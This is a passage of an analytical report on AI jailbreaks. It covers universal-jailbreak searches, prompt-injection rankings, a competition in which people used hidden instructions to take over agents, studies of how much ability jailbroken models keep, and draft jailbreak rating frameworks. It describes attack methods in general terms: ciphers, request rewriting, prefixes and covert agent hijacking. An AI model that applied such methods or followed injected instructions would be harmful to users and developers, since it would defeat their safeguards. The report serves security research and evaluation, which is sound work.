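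OpenAI expects a serious cyberattack to need dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, so the monitor's missing one cyber case in five may not matter much. If each exchange had an independent 19.4% chance of getting past the monitor, an attacker would get through five in a row only about 0.03% of the time. A universal jailbreak undermines this protection because the same text can work at every step. OpenAI therefore concentrates on universal jailbreaks and used more than 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for them. With the best one it found, the model solved 10% of the tasks in a cyber test before OpenAI added further safeguards, and none afterwards.

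### Why other rankings look different

Google's models did much better in a December 2026 ranking by Gray Swan, an AI safety company. Its Frontier Hazard Tracker covers 17 measures, including resistance to prompt injection. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers with up to 15 attempts compromised Gemini 4 Argon in 2.3% of cases and Gemini 4 Carbon in 2.5%, the best results in the ranking. Anthropic's models were close behind. Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the worst result, at 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a figure of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

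Allowing 15 attacks raises all of these figures. If the attacks were independent and equally effective, 2.3% over 15 attacks would mean about 0.16% per attack, and 94.3% would mean about 17%. The relative gap between the best and worst models would therefore be larger for a single attack.

The difference between Google's two results has at least two possible causes. One is that FAR.AI tested jailbreaks and Gray Swan tested prompt injection, which call for different defences. A filter that recognises instructions for making a chemical weapon would not normally stop an agent from forwarding a private email. To resist prompt injection, a model must avoid treating text in a document as a command, even when the command looks harmless. The benchmark comparison by Li and colleagues likewise suggests that a model's resistance to one threat is weak evidence of its resistance to another.

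The models also differed, since FAR.AI tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in the summer and the tracker's best results are for Gemini 4. Google may have made Gemini more resistant to both kinds of attack, or Gemini 3.1 Pro may already have been good at resisting prompt injection. Testing both models on both kinds of attack would distinguish these explanations.

An agent with a low rate of successful prompt injections may still be unsafe against a large number of attackers. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed a public competition in which people used hidden instructions to try to take control of agents without the user noticing. CAISI, UK AISI and several AI developers took part in the research. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and that every model failed at least once. A model that stopped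 99.8% of that many attacks would still fail hundreds of times.

Rankings of jailbreak resistance can also change within months. In August 2026, the security company F5 (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last on its leaderboard, which agrees with FAR.AI's results. In a later edition of F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, Grok 4.7 was third, ahead of Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. Either a new model or an updated filter can cause such changes. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 only about two weeks after Anthropic brought it back with new safeguards, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI have all released newer models since July, so FAR.AI's prices may no longer apply to the models their customers use.

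Developers are trying to agree on a common way to rate jailbreaks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted a framework for cyber jailbreaks, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. It scores a jailbreak from 0 to 3 on how much capability an attacker gains, how many kinds of task it works on, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. FAR.AI's prices mainly measure how easy a jailbreak is to find. The draft gives the most weight to the capability gained, so a jailbreak that costs $58 to find would still get a low rating if its answers were no more useful than what an attacker could get elsewhere.

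## How much ability a jailbroken model keeps

A jailbreak can stop a model from refusing and still leave the attacker with a poor answer. The added text may distract the model, or disguise the request so heavily that the model misreads it. Some attacks cut off the reasoning the model needs for hard problems. A model can also appear to comply but leave out the useful details. Researchers use the term "jailbreak tax" for the loss of performance that a jailbreak causes.

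### Measuring the loss on questions with known answers

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, introduced the term, although they note that the creators of StrongREJECT had already seen jailbreaks lower scores on a general-knowledge test. They define it as

jailbreak tax = (baseline accuracy − accuracy of the jailbroken answers) ÷ baseline accuracy.

The jailbreak tax is the share of its baseline accuracy that a model loses when jailbroken. The baseline is its accuracy before it was taught to refuse the questions, and the jailbroken accuracy excludes questions it still refuses. If accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, the model has lost 20 percentage points and the tax is 25%.

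Harmful requests are poorly suited to measuring how much ability a jailbroken model keeps, because few people can judge whether instructions for a weapon would work, and outsiders rarely have a version of the model that answers freely for comparison. Nikolić and colleagues therefore instructed or trained Llama 3.1 models to refuse harmless questions in school mathematics or multiple-choice biology, then used eight jailbreaks to get the models to answer them.

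Some attacks, such as filling the prompt with examples of compliant answers, reduced the model's accuracy by almost nothing. Attacks in which a second language model rewrites the request reduced it the most, by up to 92% in mathematics. How often an attack got past the refusals did not predict how much accuracy the model lost. The attacks that reduced accuracy least recovered nearly all of the model's ability, so the refusal training itself can't have done much damage to that ability.

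The team also tested refusals that a developer had trained into a model. They reworded mathematics questions to mention subjects such as bombs or drug trafficking, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 92.8% of them. Jailbreaks made it answer, but its accuracy was up to 26% lower than on questions reworded to mention unicorns and potions, which controlled for the odd wording.

### Twenty-eight jailbreaks on Claude models

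*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) reports a larger test of Anthropic's models. Most of the 28 jailbreaks came from outside testers who had attacked Anthropic's safeguards, and the rest came from published research. Nineteen encode the request, the answer or both. The team applied each jailbreak to five multiple-choice science tests, mostly in biology, and tried ten ways of prompting the model for each combination. They kept the best result because they assumed a serious attacker would also look for the best prompt.

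The table shows averages over the five tests, calculated from the accuracies that Zhu and colleagues report for each one.

| Model | Accuracy, no jailbreak | Accuracy, jailbroken | Loss in percentage points | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 61.2% | 40.8% | 20.4 | 33.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.9% | 51.9% | 16.0 | 24.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.2% | 57.3% | 12.8 | 18.6% |
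| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77.6% | 68.4% | 9.2 | 11.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 68.8% | 8.9 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 83.6% | 76.5% | 7.1 | 7.7% |

The paper's main figures, 33.1% for Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for Opus 4.6, are relative losses. They also come from different settings, since only Opus 4.6 was run with maximum thinking effort. Without it, Opus 4.6 lost about as much as Opus 4.5. The trend across models is still clear, and a jailbroken Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking beat an unmodified Sonnet 4.5 on every test.

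Nikolić and colleagues had found no such benefit from larger models when they compared Llama 3.1 at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The type of attack may explain part of the disagreement. When a second model rewrites a question, it can drop or change details that the target model can't recover, however capable it is. An encoded question keeps all its details, so a model that can decode it can answer it. When Zhu and colleagues examined answers from three of the models, decoding success correlated strongly with accuracy (0.79), and Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. The type of attack can't be the full explanation, because Nikolić and colleagues told the rewriting model in some attacks to preserve the question.

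The nine attacks that don't rely on ciphers are the closest comparison to a jailbreak prefix, because a prefix leaves the request in plain language. Under these attacks, models from Sonnet 4 upwards typically lost less than 10% of their accuracy. The strongest attack on deployed filters caused almost no loss of performance on these tests.

### Reasoning and recall

Zhu and colleagues measured how much each test depends on reasoning by comparing a model's accuracy when it answered immediately with its accuracy under the best prompt. The tests where reasoning improves accuracy most are at the bottom of the next table.

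| Test | Gain from reasoning, in points | Relative loss, Haiku 4.5 | Relative loss, Opus 4.6 | Relative loss, Opus 4.6, maximum thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP (biosecurity knowledge) | 1.1 | 33.0% | 5.9% | 2.3% |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 6.8 | 30.2% | 4.4% | 0.0% |
| VCT (virology) | 7.5 | 31.7% | 11.9% | 6.3% |
| CloningScenarios (planning DNA cloning) | 17.2 | 31.1% | 17.3% | 24.5% |
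| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 24.7 | 39.5% | 17.5% | 5.5% |

The average loss across all models was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on WMDP. Haiku 4.5 lost a lot on every test, probably because it often failed to decode the question and so never reasoned about it. The pattern is clearest in Sonnet 4.5 and the two Opus models without maximum thinking. Five tests are too few to establish it, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge, and the tests also differ in subject and length.

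CloningScenarios accounts for almost two thirds of the remaining loss in Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking. On the other four tests, the model lost about 3.5% on average. Extra thinking raised its CloningScenarios score from 75.8% to 97.0% without a jailbreak, but only from 62.7% to 73.2% with one, so the relative loss grew. The CloningScenarios questions are also long, and the median jailbreak added nearly 16,000 tokens to each. The 16,384-token output limit may have cut some attempts short.

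The scores on this test all match multiples of 1/33, which suggests that it has only 33 questions. A score of 32 out of 33 is compatible with a true accuracy from about 84% to almost 100%, so the size of this loss is uncertain.

### What harmless questions can miss

Zhu and colleagues chose biology because many of the jailbreaks were written to defeat safeguards against biological weapons. They assume that a jailbreak reduces a model's ability as much on harmful questions as on harmless ones, but there are several reasons to doubt that the two reductions match closely.

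Testing a jailbroken model on harmless questions, such as ordinary science questions, can overstate how much ability it keeps on harmful ones, where it might give vague or incomplete answers. Such a test can also understate that ability, because a model may detect a jailbreak and refuse even a harmless request inside it, as Claude v1.3 did with role play. Zhu and colleagues count such a refusal as a wrong answer, while Nikolić and colleagues leave refusals out. Suppose a model normally answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and under a jailbreak refuses 10 and answers 60 correctly. The relative loss is 25% if refusals count as wrong (a drop from 80% to 60%) and about 17% if they are left out (a drop from 80% to 66.7%, or 60 of 90).

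Multiple-choice questions also overstate how much ability a jailbroken model keeps, because they supply answer options that an attacker seeking a working procedure would not have. WMDP questions have four options, so guessing alone scores 25%. Haiku 4.5's score fell from 82.2% to 55.1%, which is a loss of 33%, or about 47% when counting only the part of the score above 25%. In half of the ten prompting methods, the model received the options in plain text after the encoded question, so it could make an educated guess even if it had not understood the question.

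The attacker also lacks the correct answers, which let Zhu and colleagues pick the best of ten prompts. No single prompt was best more than about a fifth of the time.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that a safety case, a developer's argument that a model is safe enough to release, should not assume that jailbreaks make the model much less capable. Their evidence supports that advice, since even one effective jailbreak that preserves most of the model's ability would defeat such an argument. The evidence supports the claim in the paper's title less strongly, because they tested only one company's models and most of the 28 jailbreaks no longer get past Anthropic's filters.

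### Why quality sometimes falls

Complexity explains much of the variation in accuracy loss among the 28 jailbreaks. The more tokens a jailbreak added, the more accuracy models tended to lose, with a rank correlation of 0.69. This was true of attacks with and without ciphers. How unusual the text was for a model had no clear effect. But complexity can't explain why Gemini 3 Pro's average score on the tasks it accepted fell by about a third under Yildirim's short, plainly worded prefix.

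Lost reasoning better explains the results for GPT-OSS-120B, which did much worse at mathematics when a forced opening made it skip its reasoning. Ciphers may also impair reasoning, though less directly. Guo, Sleight and Roger (2025, cited by Zhu and colleagues) found that models reason badly when they must write their reasoning in a cipher, even one they can translate accurately. A prefix that leaves the model free to reason in plain language should avoid this problem.

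Either partial refusal or distraction may explain why GLM-5.2's answers are less detailed under public jailbreaks. Testing the same jailbreaks on similar harmless requests could show which explanation is right. If the jailbreaks distract the model, its answers to those requests should also get worse, whereas partial refusal should affect only the harmful answers. Yildirim ran AgentHarm's benign tasks only without the prefix, so the study can't show which explanation fits Gemini 3 Pro.

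There is some evidence that jailbreaks can greatly reduce an agent's performance even when the model never refuses. Zhu and colleagues tested a version of Opus 4.6 that developers had trained to help without refusing. They gave it 30 open-ended biology tasks to complete with tools and other agents. Under nine jailbreaks, its average score fell from 58.6% to about 35%, a relative loss of 40%. The loss was only 1.7% under one attack and 75.6% under another. Agents work through many steps, and an early mistake can spoil the later ones.

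The team calls these results preliminary. They adapted the jailbreaks from attacks on single questions, and the agents only partly followed the encoded ones, so a more careful attacker might preserve more of the agent's ability. According to Nikolić and colleagues, AgentHarm found little loss of ability in jailbroken agents but tested only one jailbreak. DeepSeek 3.2 also performed at least as well on harmful tasks with Yildirim's prefix as on benign tasks without it. A long attack that interferes with every step is therefore likely to reduce an agent's ability much more than a few plain lines at the start.

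### Rating a jailbreak by what it adds

The jailbreak tax also matters for the Frontier Model Forum's draft Jailbreak Rating Framework, which gives the most weight to capability gain when rating cyber jailbreaks. The Forum released the draft in November 2026 and is accepting comments until 21 December, according to Kumari in *Explained*. The Forum advises against relying on the draft before then.

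Tom's Hardware describes the lowest and highest scores on the framework's four scales:

| Scale | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing tools or models | About as capable in an attack as a model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target | Works across at least two unrelated kinds of cyber task without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | Needs skilled people to steer it | A novice can use it with little effort, and the work is automated |
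| Ease of discovery | Needs great expense, special access or specialised infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The first two scales measure severity and the last two measure likelihood. Evaluators add the scores to reach a rating from low to critical, but the capability gain score limits how low or high that rating can be. A high score for gain requires a low jailbreak tax, because a model that loses much of its skill under a jailbreak no longer performs close to a model without safeguards.

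A hypothetical prefix is publicly available online and can be pasted in front of a request. It works on two unrelated kinds of cyber task, and the model then does the work by itself, so the prefix scores 3 each for scope, deployment and discovery. If the jailbroken model can do only what free tools already do, its capability gain is 0. The total is then 9 out of 12, but the ceiling keeps the rating at the bottom of the scale. If the same prefix works on a much stronger model, and that model keeps almost all of its ability, the gain rises to 3, the total to 12, and the rating to critical.

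The rating can also fall without any change to the jailbreak or the model. Anthropic published a similar draft scale in July 2026 and illustrated this with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been severe at the time if it let a model find the flaw before any other tool could. Today it would score zero for capability gain, because every scanner detects the flaw. A capable open-weight model without refusals could likewise lower the ratings of jailbreaks for closed models, since attackers could use that model instead, but the danger would remain.

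Anthropic's draft also lowers the score for capability gain when only some of a jailbroken model's outputs work and the attacker needs expertise to pick them out. Average accuracy does not capture this. If two jailbreaks each leave a model right 70% of the time, but one produces obvious failures and the other convincing mistakes, a novice will get much more use out of the first. Cyber tasks are well suited to measuring this difference because a tester can run an exploit in a closed environment and see whether it works. Nikolić and colleagues suggest that developers give researchers access to versions of their models that don't refuse, which would supply the missing baseline for such tests.
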